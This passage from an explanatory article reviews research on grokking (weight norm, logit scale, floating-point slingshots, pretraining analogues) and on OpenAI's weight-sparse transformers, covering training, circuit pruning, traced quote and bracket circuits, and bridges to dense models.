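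Grokking while the weight norm rises is hard to reconcile with *Omnigrok*, which requires the norm to fall. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) separated the effect of the weight norm from that of logit scale. Larger weights normally produce larger logits, so Truong held the norm fixed and divided the logits by an adjustable constant before computing the loss. Raising the norm by 15% made grokking take about 3.4 times as long. Restoring the original logit scale while keeping the norm raised removed 83% of the extra time for arithmetic modulo 59 and 89% for modulo 97. The time needed to memorize the data hardly changed.

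When these networks are trained with cross-entropy, large weights delay generalization mainly because they produce large logits. Truong also tried squared error, which penalizes logits that overshoot their target. Raising the weight norm still lengthened training by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, but not through the size of the logits. *Omnigrok* used squared error for its handwritten digits, so the two accounts may each be right about different experiments.

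### Grokking without weight decay

Several of these explanations have trouble accounting for OpenAI's best-known run, which trained on division for a million steps without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' network never generalized without some form of regularization. *Omnigrok*'s explanation requires something to shrink the weights, although its experiment on molecules also worked without weight decay, which the paper attributes to some hidden regularizing effect of training. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete here. They suggest that gradient descent itself prefers efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does, which would fit the longer delay. They did not test this.

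Prieto and colleagues argue that a larger training set is harder to overfit, so collapse comes later and the network may find the rule first. OpenAI trained on half of the division table, while Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of their own table. Power and colleagues also report that validation loss in the million-step run rose until about step 100,000, as it would if the network were growing more confident in wrong answers.

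Rounding errors may even have helped that run. In long training without weight decay, the loss sometimes repeatedly jumps up and then recovers. Earlier researchers had named these jumps slingshots and linked them to grokking. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that computing just the loss in 64-bit arithmetic made the jumps disappear.

In their explanation, rounding first wipes out the signal for the right answers and leaves tiny signals for the wrong ones, with nothing to balance them. These slowly inflate the values inside the network until some training examples are close to being misclassified and their missing signal suddenly returns. Because the Adam optimizer takes larger steps when recent signals have been small, the next update is typically about 50 times larger than the one before. The network's loss then jumps back to the level of random guessing.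 On division modulo 97, the task in OpenAI's run, each jump in loss came with a step up in test accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also cite a theoretical estimate that plain gradient descent with cross-entropy and no weight decay would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok. The late generalization in OpenAI's most famous graph may therefore be partly due to the limits of computer arithmetic. OpenAI's use of small random batches may also have contributed, since its own experiments showed that such randomness helps.

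Another theory explains grokking without relying on weight decay or rounding. According to this theory, a network first fits the data using its random starting features, which hardly change, and learns useful features only later. This accounts for grokking in shallow networks trained with squared error, but Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings.

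The efficiency account has the most impressive evidence, because it predicted ungrokking before anyone had seen it. It explains which solution a network settles on when weight decay is present. The growth of logits better explains why the network takes so long to get there under cross-entropy, and why training can stall without weight decay. Neither account gives a general formula for the length of the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still described why grokking takes so long as an unresolved question. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which the delay depends jointly on the starting weights, the strength of the pattern, the regularization and the amount of data per input dimension. If real networks are similar, the delay may have no single cause.

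### Grokking outside neural networks

Grokking can occur without a neural network. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts new values from their similarity to known ones. The somewhat contrived regression example had two training points, three misleading extra features, and starting weights that strongly favored those features. The model fit the training points early, but validation accuracy caught up only after about 1,000 epochs.

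Miller and colleagues propose that grokking can occur whenever training penalizes both error and complexity. A model may first reach a complicated solution with low error, then move toward a simpler one that generalizes. When they removed the complexity penalty, neither their regression model nor their Gaussian processes grokked. They found that the delay before a neural network generalized grew roughly exponentially as they added meaningless random inputs to arithmetic problems.

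Their definition is loose enough to include gradual improvements, and final validation accuracy did not always reach 100%. Neil Mallinar, Mikhail Belkin and co-authors matched OpenAI's experiments more closely in 2024 work that Prieto and colleagues cite. They produced grokking on modular arithmetic itself, without a neural network or gradient-based training. Softmax collapse can't cause the delay in a regression model trained with squared error, so it is at most one of several causes.

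### Delays in training language models

Grokking is hard to define for language model pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that pretraining usually makes only about one pass through the data, so the model does not keep training for long after it has fit all its data.

That study examined large mixture-of-experts models, the same type as gpt-oss-120b. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the study for defining grokking by training loss alone, without a validation set. It adds that the models were fine-tuned before testing, which makes it unclear whether the effects came from pretraining.

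Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text. The training used a single graphics processor, as the grokking experiments did. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model passes on a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

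To imitate a training set and a validation set, they checked whether the key phrase from either sentence, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", appeared word for word in the training text. They defined the delay as

delay = step at which unexposed pairs reach 80% accuracy − step at which exposed pairs do

Over 2,000 steps of training, the 60-million-parameter model showed delays of 100 to 900 steps in five areas of grammar and no delay in a sixth. The smaller and larger models generally followed the same pattern.

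These five areas came from a benchmark of 67. The researchers had excluded areas that the models learned too early or never learned well, and those whose key phrases they could not use. This was reasonable for measuring a delay, but it means the results can't show how common such delays are. The researchers also compared each delay with those from 1,000 random divisions of the same sentences, which ruled out group size as the cause. Phrases found in the training text could still be easier because they contain more common words.

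This is probably not the same phenomenon as OpenAI's. The models had not memorized their training text, and their training loss was still falling smoothly. "Unexposed" means only that a particular phrase was missing, and the models had presumably seen the same grammatical rule in many other sentences. In OpenAI's million-step run, by contrast, the network stayed near chance on new equations long after it had memorized its training set.

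The explanations of grokking don't easily apply to the effect Muckatira and colleagues describe either. Weight decay can't remove a memorized solution that never formed, and runaway logits arise only after a network gets its training examples right. The two effects share a broad pattern, in which a model handles familiar cases before it learns the rule behind them, and Muckatira and colleagues are careful to call theirs an analogue. A stricter test would have to repeat the same text until the model memorized it, then continue training.

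## Weight-sparse transformers (2025): training and circuit extraction

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain how a small transformer adds, even though adding was all it did. Six OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao changed how the network is trained, so that there would be less to untangle afterward. They released their paper in November 2025, and it later appeared in the 2026 program of ICML, a major machine learning conference. OpenAI describes the "central research bet" as a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections.

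### Why fewer connections might help

Each neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from and writes to every residual channel, which makes 4,096 connections at a width of 2,048. The network can therefore spread a concept over hundreds of channels, because any neuron that uses the concept can read them all. A neuron with a dozen connections can't, so it can use a concept only if that concept is stored in one or a few channels. Gao and colleagues expected that limiting connections would make a model less likely to spread concepts across channels or use more neurons than necessary for each concept.

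In most earlier work, researchers left the network unchanged and trained a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They then looked for circuits among those entries. Gao and colleagues object that such circuits are readable partly because they skip over complicated calculations that nobody fully understands, so they may reflect the dictionary as well as the model. They also note that the circuits can be very large, citing work by Samuel Marks and co-authors in which explaining a behavior took thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

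*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) restricts a model's activations rather than its weights. Each MLP layer in the paper's main model has 8,192 neurons with dense connections, but only the eight most active neurons keep their values at any one time. This limits how many neurons are active at once, while weight sparsity limits which neurons can influence each other. The paper also reports small circuits, with a median of 12 neurons, but each explains a single prediction, whereas each circuit in the OpenAI study has to work for every prompt in a task.

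Researchers disagree about how tangled ordinary networks are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about 70% of the neurons in a sample from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that describing some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture.

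### Training with a fixed number of connections

The models are GPT-2-style transformers trained to predict Python code. Most have eight layers, a width of 2,048 and a maximum context of 256 tokens. The standard formula gives about 403 million weights for this shape. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) reports a total of about 415.7 million parameters for networks it trained with the same depth and width.

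Gao and colleagues control L0, the number of weights that are not zero, with a simple rule. Each training step has two parts:

1. The AdamW optimizer updates all the weights in the usual way, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. The fraction it keeps is the same for every matrix.

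The rule applies to the embeddings and biases (constants that the network adds to its sums) as well.

A connection that disappears at one step can return later, because the optimizer still calculates gradients for it. But it restarts from zero each time, so it returns only if a single update makes it larger than the weakest surviving weight. Gao and colleagues think their method could explore different sets of connections more efficiently than it does.

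Training begins with a dense network, and the permitted number of nonzero weights falls steadily to its final limit over the first half of the run, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Sparser networks needed larger training steps, so the researchers multiply the step size by 1/√L0. For the sparsest models, which keep about one weight in a thousand, this factor grows about 32-fold during training. Without this adjustment, the gradual reduction brought no benefit.

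The team also tried adding a smooth estimate of L0 to the loss, so that gradient descent itself would push weights to zero. In a small language modeling test, this gave a slightly higher loss than the simpler rule at every level of sparsity.

Several further choices make the models easier to read:

- **Active units:** At each point where the network reads, calculates or writes something, only the quarter of the values with the largest magnitudes stay on. A little of this activation sparsity helped on top of weight sparsity, but too much made the trade-off between capability and interpretability worse.
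- **Normalization:** GPT-2 repeatedly subtracts the average of the residual channels from each channel, so an empty channel doesn't stay at zero. The sparse models only rescale the channels, which keeps zero as zero.
- **Attention heads:** Each head has only 16 channels. The researchers had the impression that small heads are more likely to have a single meaning, though they make the hardware less efficient.
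- **Word pairs:** A separate table stores how likely each token is to follow each other token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorize this.

The last item is the only dense part of the network. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, while the sparsest models in the study have an L0 (number of nonzero weights) of 0.9 million, so the published counts evidently leave the table out. Leaving it out seems reasonable because anyone can look up what an entry means, but the model's predictions don't come from the sparse weights alone.

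Gao and colleagues report several flaws in their procedure. They guaranteed most neurons at least four connections to keep them from going permanently silent, but this raised the loss, and they are not sure they would do it again. A programming error made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse within a few steps in the middle of training. Fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse, so they left the error in. They warn that many experiments used slightly different settings, which makes numbers from different graphs hard to compare.

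### Adding width without adding connections

Doubling the width of an ordinary transformer quadruples the number of weights. With a sparse transformer, the researchers can double the width while keeping L0, the number of nonzero weights, the same, which spreads the same number of connections among twice as many neurons and channels.

The formula for parameters shows what this does to each neuron, which has 2d of the roughly 12 × layers × d² possible weights in a model of width d. Since every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights,

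connections per neuron ≈ 2d × L0 / (12 × layers × d²) = L0 / (6 × layers × d)

The estimate ignores embeddings and biases. For eight layers and an L0 of 3.7 million, one of the values in the study, it gives:

| Width | Possible weights | Share that is nonzero | Connections per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 101 million | 1 in 27 | 75 |
| 2,048 | 403 million | 1 in 109 | 38 |
| 4,096 | 1.6 billion | 1 in 435 | 19 |

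The middle row agrees with OpenAI's description of a few dozen connections per neuron.

A wider model with the same L0 can also represent more functions. It can imitate the narrower model by leaving its extra neurons unused. The model learns where to put its connections as well as how strong to make them, and a wider model has many more places to put them. According to Gao and colleagues, the information needed to specify which weights are nonzero grows roughly as L0 × log N, where N is the total number of parameters. Doubling the width quadruples N, which adds two bits for each nonzero weight, or about 7.4 million bits in the example.

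### Twenty small tasks

To test whether the networks really are easier to understand, Gao and colleagues needed behaviors simple enough to isolate. They wrote 20 tasks in Python code, including these:

| What the model has to notice | The two options |
|---|---|
| Whether a string began with a single or double quote | a matching single or double quote |
| Whether a variable started as a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
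| How deeply a list is nested | one closing bracket or two |
| Whether a loop is a `for` loop or a `while` loop | `in` or a colon |
| Whether a file's name suggests reading or writing | `'r'` or `'w'` |
| Whether a loop has one or two variables | `range` or `enumerate` |

The prompts come in pairs that differ as little as possible. In the quote task, only the opening quote changes, so the model can't predict the answer from the rest of the line. In the set-or-string task, only the line that creates the variable changes.

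The tasks are narrow, and they overlap, since one is a version of the set-or-string task that uses the same variable name in every prompt. The tasks test whether the training method produces small circuits for simple rules. That is a necessary first step, but it can't show whether the method would produce small circuits for behavior that has no simple rule.

### Finding the circuit for a task

A trained network contains far more than any one of these tasks requires, so the researchers prune it to find the smallest part that still gives good answers.

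They remove nodes, each of which is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. If one neuron reads from one channel and writes to another, the circuit has three nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and two edges (the nonzero weights into and out of the neuron). Reading from a second channel would add one node and one edge. These nodes are much smaller than those in many earlier studies, some of which treated a whole attention head as a single node.

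The program removes a node by mean ablation, which freezes the node's activation at its average value over the training data. The frozen node still gives the rest of the network a typical input, but it no longer carries information about the prompt.

A network of this size has far too many combinations of nodes to try them all, so Gao and colleagues let gradient descent choose. They give each node a number between −1 and 1. The node is on if its number is positive, and frozen otherwise. The program then adjusts these numbers, leaving the network's weights alone, to minimize

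task loss + c × number of nodes kept

The search for a good value of c starts at 0.0001. At that value, removing 100 nodes is worthwhile if it raises the task loss by less than 0.01.

Gradient descent cannot train a switch directly, because a slight change in a node's number usually has no effect, and at zero the node suddenly turns on or off. In the backward pass, the program therefore uses the slope of a smooth, S-shaped curve in place of the switch.

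Gao and colleagues call the circuits global because each circuit includes the same nodes for every prompt in the task and at every token.

Pruning continues until the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer (−ln 0.86 ≈ 0.15). Guessing evenly between the two options would give a loss of 0.69. Pruned networks often assign probabilities that are too high or too low, so the program also rescales and shifts their final scores before measuring the loss. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this adjustment is principled in general.

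The results depend heavily on the settings, including c. An automatic tuning program made 256 pruning runs for each model and task, or 5,120 runs per model across all 20 tasks, and the later runs found much better circuits than the first ones. Learned pruning found far smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the loss, but it often left in a few nodes that did almost nothing, which the researchers had to remove by hand when studying individual circuits. The reported sizes are therefore upper limits, and a better search might find smaller circuits in the same models.

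The study measures interpretability mainly by the number of edges in each task's circuit. It combines these counts across tasks with a geometric mean, which keeps one difficult task from dominating the result. For three circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 370.

### Smaller circuits at the same loss

Gao and colleagues first compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts Python code about equally well. They pruned both to a range of target losses. At any given loss, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller. In both models, more accurate circuits had more edges.

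Matching the models on loss rules out the trivial explanation that the sparse model has simple circuits only because it performs worse. However, the sparse model needs far more computing power to reach the same loss, so the comparison is not equal in every respect.

The counting method may also account for some of the gap. The program prunes only nodes, so every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes counts as an edge, however small it is. In a dense model, ten neurons that read from ten channels and write to ten others have 200 edges, whether or not the task depends on them all. In a sparse model, most of those 200 weights would be zero. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be ideal, and doing so would make a dense circuit that depends on only a few of its edges look smaller.

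Even if a circuit can do a task alone, the complete network might normally use a different part. Gao and colleagues therefore also ran the reverse test, freezing only the nodes in the circuit and leaving everything else running. Performance on the task collapsed. This result alone would be weak evidence, because damage to any shared component, such as the channels that carry the final answer, could have the same effect. Together, the two tests are stronger evidence that the network relies on the nodes in the circuit.

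### Capability against interpretability

The researchers then trained models with L0 between 0.9 million and 14.8 million and roughly ten million to a billion total parameters. They varied the width and kept the number of layers the same. For each model, they plotted loss on Python code, as a measure of capability, against circuit size.

Lowering L0 (the number of nonzero weights) while holding the total number of weights fixed made the model's circuits smaller and easier to read, but made the model worse at predicting code.

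Increasing the total number of parameters while holding L0 fixed improved both capability and interpretability. This is the study's most encouraging result because it suggests that a wide enough model can be made more interpretable without losing capability. It also fits the calculation above, in which a wider model has fewer connections per neuron and more freedom in placing them.

Training on more text lowered the loss, as usual, but generally made the pruned circuits larger. The researchers didn't find that it improved the trade-off.

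The circuits in this series mostly average between about 500 and 4,000 edges, which is small for a language model but too many to follow by eye. The study's best-known circuit, which closes quotes, has nine edges and is much simpler than the typical one.

Gao and colleagues also report a limit to the trend in their abstract. They had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

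### Circuit size is only a proxy

A small circuit may still be hard for a person to understand. Gao and colleagues call circuit size a proxy for interpretability and say their definition misses part of what people mean by the word. Some concepts, especially in more complex tasks, were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, although much less than in dense models.

A node is easier to explain if it is simply on or off than if its exact strength also carries information. The researchers therefore forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values and measured how much the task loss rose. The results were noisy, but the loss generally rose less in wider models with the same L0, which also had smaller circuits. Lowering L0 made circuits smaller but made the loss rise more, so the sparsest model is the most interpretable by circuit size but not by this test.

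The test is also an imperfect measure. Some nodes took three easily understood values, for positions outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured interpretability by examining individual weights, without reference to specific tasks. For about 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models, they found a short description of when the weight matters and confirmed it on new text. The figures for two dense models were 1.5% and 0.4%. This supports the claim that sparse training helps, but most of the weights sampled from the sparse model still lack a simple explanation.

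### How faithful the circuits are

Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reflects what the whole network computes. Gao and colleagues measure it mainly with mean ablation, which they admit falls short of a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Lawrence Chan and co-authors proposed that test in 2022. It makes two demands on an explanation:

- **Equal meaning:** If the explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping one for the other must not hurt performance.
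- **Irrelevance:** If the explanation leaves a node out, replacing its value with any value it took on other text must not hurt performance.

The circuits meet the first demand for some tasks but not in general, as the experiment with two-valued nodes showed. Mean ablation is a weaker version of the second demand. Suppose a node outside the circuit swings between −1 and 1, with an average of zero, and disturbs the circuit whenever it is far from zero. Mean ablation freezes the node at zero, which removes the disturbance, so the circuit appears to work well. Replacing the node's value with values it takes on randomly chosen other text would keep the disturbance and expose the problem. In early experiments, the researchers found the second demand alone much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

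The researchers still think mean ablation is a reasonable compromise. Freezing nodes at their mean activation can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally, but they expect this to make a circuit look worse much more often than better. They are more concerned that freezing could remove variation the network depends on. Partly to reduce that risk, they also deleted the circuit from the intact network, which confirmed that the nodes they had kept matter.

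They also compared mean ablation with activation patching, a common alternative that gives a node the value it had on the other prompt of the pair. Patching made good scores much easier to get, but it overlooks anything the two prompts share. In the set-or-string task, for example, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. The network has to carry that name to the end of the text to look up the variable's type, but patching replaces the name with itself, so the nodes that carry it seem irrelevant. Mean ablation erases the name, so those nodes have to stay in the circuit.

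Other researchers have since questioned how much a circuit that passes such tests can show. Sheng and Fu found that whether two networks appear to share a circuit depends on the methods used to extract and compare the circuits. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduces the main results of the OpenAI study but presents evidence that the pruned circuits differ from the calculations the full models perform.

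## Three traced circuits and the attempt to link them to dense models

Circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability, so Gao and colleagues also traced three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these are favorable cases. Each circuit took about a researcher-day, including time to remove nodes that pruning had missed. They checked their description of each node by replacing the node's activation with its activation on another prompt.

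The circuits come from two models. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the published code, the quote-closing circuit comes from an older model with 118 million parameters, including those set to zero. The team trained this model by a slightly different method, applying several limits on the number of nonzero weights simultaneously. The other two circuits come from a model with 475 million parameters.

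### Closing a quotation

In the first task, the model reads a line of Python such as `print("circuit sparsity` and has to choose between `")` and `')`. A parenthesis and the quote mark after it form a single token here, so the string opens with either `("` or `('`. The model handles the line as follows:

1. **At the opening quote:** The embedding puts a signal in one residual channel for `("` and in another for `('`. Two neurons in the first MLP layer turn this into two new signals. One is positive for both kinds of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
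2. **At the words inside the string:** Neither signal is active.
3. **At the last token:** An attention head in the eleventh layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query is the same positive number every time, so the opening quote gets the highest score. The head copies the quote's type to the last token, where a positive value favors `")` and a negative one favors `')`.

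The words in between hardly matter, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the opening quote scores 6 and every other token scores 0. With nine other tokens, the quote gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or 98%, of the head's attention. With 50 others, it still gets 89%.

The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the MLP layer, two nodes read from the residual stream, two are neurons and two write the results. The attention head has two reading nodes, a query, a key, a value and one writing node. Six of the edges are in the MLP layer and three are in the attention head. The query needs no edge because it is constant.

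Gao and colleagues also checked two parts of this account on their general training data. Fixing the query at a constant raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero, so treating the query as constant is a good approximation but not exact. The channel that receives the head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked that channel as a good example, and some of the circuit's other nodes also respond to unrelated things.

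The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses nine of them. A single neuron in an ordinary network can have thousands of edges. Because there are so few to check here, the researchers are optimistic that someone could discover the circuit without knowing the task in advance, by starting from one of these parts and following its edges.

### Counting brackets

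In the second task, the model has to close a list of numbers. A flat list such as `values = [5, 3` needs `]`, and a nested one such as `values = [[5, 3` needs `]]`. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that the model works in three steps:

1. **Detect:** The embedding of `[` puts a signal in three residual channels. An attention head in the third layer adds these together in one value channel, which is active at every opening bracket.
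2. **Average:** The head's query is almost zero, so all tokens get the same score, and the head simply averages the bracket signal over the text so far. It writes the average to a residual channel, where a larger number stands for deeper nesting.
3. **Apply a threshold:** A head in the fifth layer uses this number as its query. The head also has an attention sink, a learned constant that competes with the tokens for attention but adds nothing to the output. If the depth signal is weak, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. If the signal is strong, the tokens outscore the sink and the head writes a value that favors `]]`.

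The sink turns a gradual quantity into a nearly yes-or-no result. If attention were split between the sink and just one token, that token would get 0.7% of the attention if it scored 5 below the sink and 99.3% if it scored 5 above.

The weak point is the average, which depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets:

depth signal = opening brackets / tokens so far

For a small example, count every word, number, symbol and line break as one token, and suppose the model chooses `]]` when the signal is above 0.2:

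| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Model's choice | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `values = [5, 3` | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | `]` | `]` |
| `values = [[5, 3` | 2 | 7 | 0.29 | `]]` | `]]` |
| The same nested list with ten numbers | 2 | 23 | 0.09 | `]` | `]]` |
| `# [` on one line, then `values = [5, 3` | 2 | 9 | 0.22 | `]]` | `]` |

The long nested list has a weaker signal than the short flat one, so it looks shallower. In the last row, the list looks deeper than it is because a stray bracket in a comment counts as part of it.

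Both failures occurred in the real model. When the researchers put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]`. When they lengthened a nested list to about 70 elements, the depth signal fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.1, and `]` became the model's more likely output. Gao and colleagues call this context dilution.

The long-list test is better evidence that the full model uses the circuit than the circuit's accuracy on its own task is. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises the worry that pruning can produce a circuit that the full model doesn't use. But the researchers predicted from the circuit that long lists would mislead the unpruned model, and the lists did mislead it.

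Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the failure is not peculiar to sparse training. Dense models may fail because they also average over brackets, but the researchers give no figures for these models and did not trace a circuit in them. A model that tracked depth in some other way might also fail on a long list.

The published diagram of the bracket circuit has seven nodes and four edges, which makes the circuit look simpler than it is. The six channels in the explanation have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels in the fourth layer and 48 neurons in the last layer, with another 1,217 edges.

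The researchers left out the fourth layer's attention, for example, because it seems mostly to amplify the third layer's depth signal. Both layers write to the same depth channel, and their signals rise and fall together. Replacing the fourth layer's signal with a rescaled copy of the third layer's raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting it. The researchers therefore scaled up the third layer to compensate for dropping the fourth. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if used freely.

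### Tracking the type of a variable

The first line of the third task sets a variable, `current`, to either an empty set (`set()`) or an empty string (`""`). Several lines later `current` appears again, and the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

This is hard because a token can receive information only from itself and the tokens before it. At the end of the text, the model has the variable's name and must determine its type. The earlier `current` token matches the name, but it comes before `set()` and so contains nothing about the type. The `set()` token contains the type, but initially has nothing connecting it to the name.

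The model appears to solve the problem with two attention steps. A head in the fifth layer copies the name `current` onto the `set()` token just after it. A head in the seventh layer then uses the name as both query and key to match the last `current` with that `set()` token, and copies the type to the end of the text.

Gao and colleagues offer this only as a partial explanation. The two heads use four query-key channels and three value channels, not all of which have a clear meaning on their own. The variable also has the same name in every prompt, so the circuit might not work for other names. OpenAI calls partial explanations like this one "predictive of model behavior", but the paper's tests on unusual inputs all concern brackets.

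The number of edges gives an idea of how hard it would be to find each circuit without a task to guide the search:

| Circuit | Parts in the explanation | Their edges to the rest of the network | Researchers' view of finding it without the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41 | optimistic |
| Brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for the parts left out | likely difficult |
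| Variable type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | may be difficult |

The last column matters because the researchers wrote these tasks knowing what behavior to look for. Someone inspecting a model for unexpected behavior would have no such task to start from.

### Building bridges to a dense model

All three circuits are from models that OpenAI trained to be readable. The models people use are dense, so Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one.

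The researchers had some evidence that sparse and dense models behave alike. Tokens that are hard for a sparse model to predict are mostly hard for a dense one too, and the correlation is about as strong as it is between two dense models trained from different random starts. But models can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

To link the models more directly, the researchers train a new sparse model together with bridges that translate between its activations and those of the dense model. There is one bridge before each attention part and each MLP, so a four-layer model has eight. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts it back. Both multiply the activations by a learned matrix, and the encoder then sets all but the largest values to zero.

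The sparse model still learns to predict the next token, but three further terms in the loss tie it to the dense model:

- **Reconstruction:** The encoder's output should match the sparse model's activations, and the decoder's output should match the dense model's.
- **Dense to sparse:** The program runs the dense model up to some point, encodes the result and lets the sparse model finish. The final probabilities should match those of the dense model.
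- **Sparse to dense:** The program starts with the sparse model, decodes the result and lets the dense model finish. Again, the probabilities should match the dense model's.

Reconstruction alone might not be enough, since a small error can change the prediction if it affects something that later layers rely on. The two output terms penalize such errors directly. Ideally, Gao and colleagues would train on every mixture of dense and sparse parts, which for eight parts means 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, but they used only those that switch once from one model to the other.

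With the bridges in place, a researcher can choose one channel in the sparse model, change it, and carry the change into the dense model. At each token,

change in dense model = strength × (new value − old value) × decoder row

The decoder row lists the numbers by which the bridge multiplies that channel, one for each channel of the dense model. The researchers also rescale it because activations in the two models differ in size. The strength ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full change).

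Suppose a channel is 3 when the string has a double quote and −3 when it has a single quote, and its decoder row is (0.1, 0, −0.2). Switching from double to single at full strength changes the channel by −6, which adds −6 × (0.1, 0, −0.2) = (−0.6, 0, 1.2) to the dense model's activations. This edit doesn't require knowing in advance how the dense model represents quotes.

### Two tests in a four-layer model

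Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks, using one four-layer dense model and a separate four-layer sparse model for each task. In both cases they pruned the sparse model to find its circuit, then picked a channel that seemed important and easy to interpret.

The first test again used quotation marks. The sparse model had a circuit much like the one described above, including a channel for the type of quote. The researchers gave the dense model a string with a double quote and used the bridge to shift its activations toward a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

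The second test used the phrases `while True`, which a colon should follow, and `return True`, which should end the line. One channel in the sparse model was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model `return True` and shifted its activations toward `while True`. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than that of a single quote in the first test.

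These results show that an interpretable channel in a sparse model can correspond to a set of activations that influences the dense model's output in the expected way, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. Because training forced the two models to match, the results also don't show whether a sparse model trained alone would have developed the same parts as the dense one.

The published graphs compare the bridge with random changes and with no change. A stronger test would also compare it with a simpler method that needs no sparse model: steering the dense model with the difference between its own activations on the two prompts.

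The researchers say only that the results are consistent with "at least partially successful editing". Two hand-picked channels and one very small dense model are limited evidence, and Gao and colleagues' abstract in the 2026 ICML program still describes this part of the work as preliminary.

### Later work on explaining dense models

Later work on bridges has so far produced more tools than findings. OpenAI released two bridged models, including the one behind its published results. The code accompanying *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* can train bridges, but the article reports no experiments with them. An outside user, asher577, published *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, a two-layer sparse model with bridges to a small dense model of text in the style of children's stories, but did not include an analysis of what the bridges do.

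Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid the need for a second model. They approximate a matrix W from a trained dense model as the product of two matrices, A and B, in which most entries are zero. This creates a layer of intermediate units between A and B, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. A unit with five of each has ten edges, compared with 2,000 if A and B were dense and W had 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs.

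A and B can't reproduce W perfectly with so few nonzero entries. The method therefore concentrates on the inputs that the model actually encounters, by minimizing

average of ‖hW − hAB‖²

over samples of h, the activations that enter the matrix. The researchers then look for circuits among the intermediate units, again using mean ablation.

They compared the method with transcoders, small networks trained to imitate an MLP layer, and with another way of splitting up a model's weights. When the replacements matched the original model about equally well, the new method generally needed fewer edges to reach the same performance on a task. It also used less than 1% of the data that the trained alternatives used.

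The method works on much larger models than the one in OpenAI's bridge tests, including the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B. But Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in that model, so the resulting circuit covers a single step of the calculation. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, after further training the nonzero entries to keep approximation errors from building up.

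## Why the weight-sparse models are small

Yan and colleagues could work on a model with 27 billion parameters because someone else had already trained it. One reason they give for starting from a dense model is that training sparse models takes extra computation. Gao and colleagues trained their sparse models from scratch, and the largest had about a billion parameters, nearly all of them zero. In explaining why their models are small, they stress the computation required most, but their discussion and appendices give other reasons, including one that might remain even with more computing power.

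### The cost of scattered zeros

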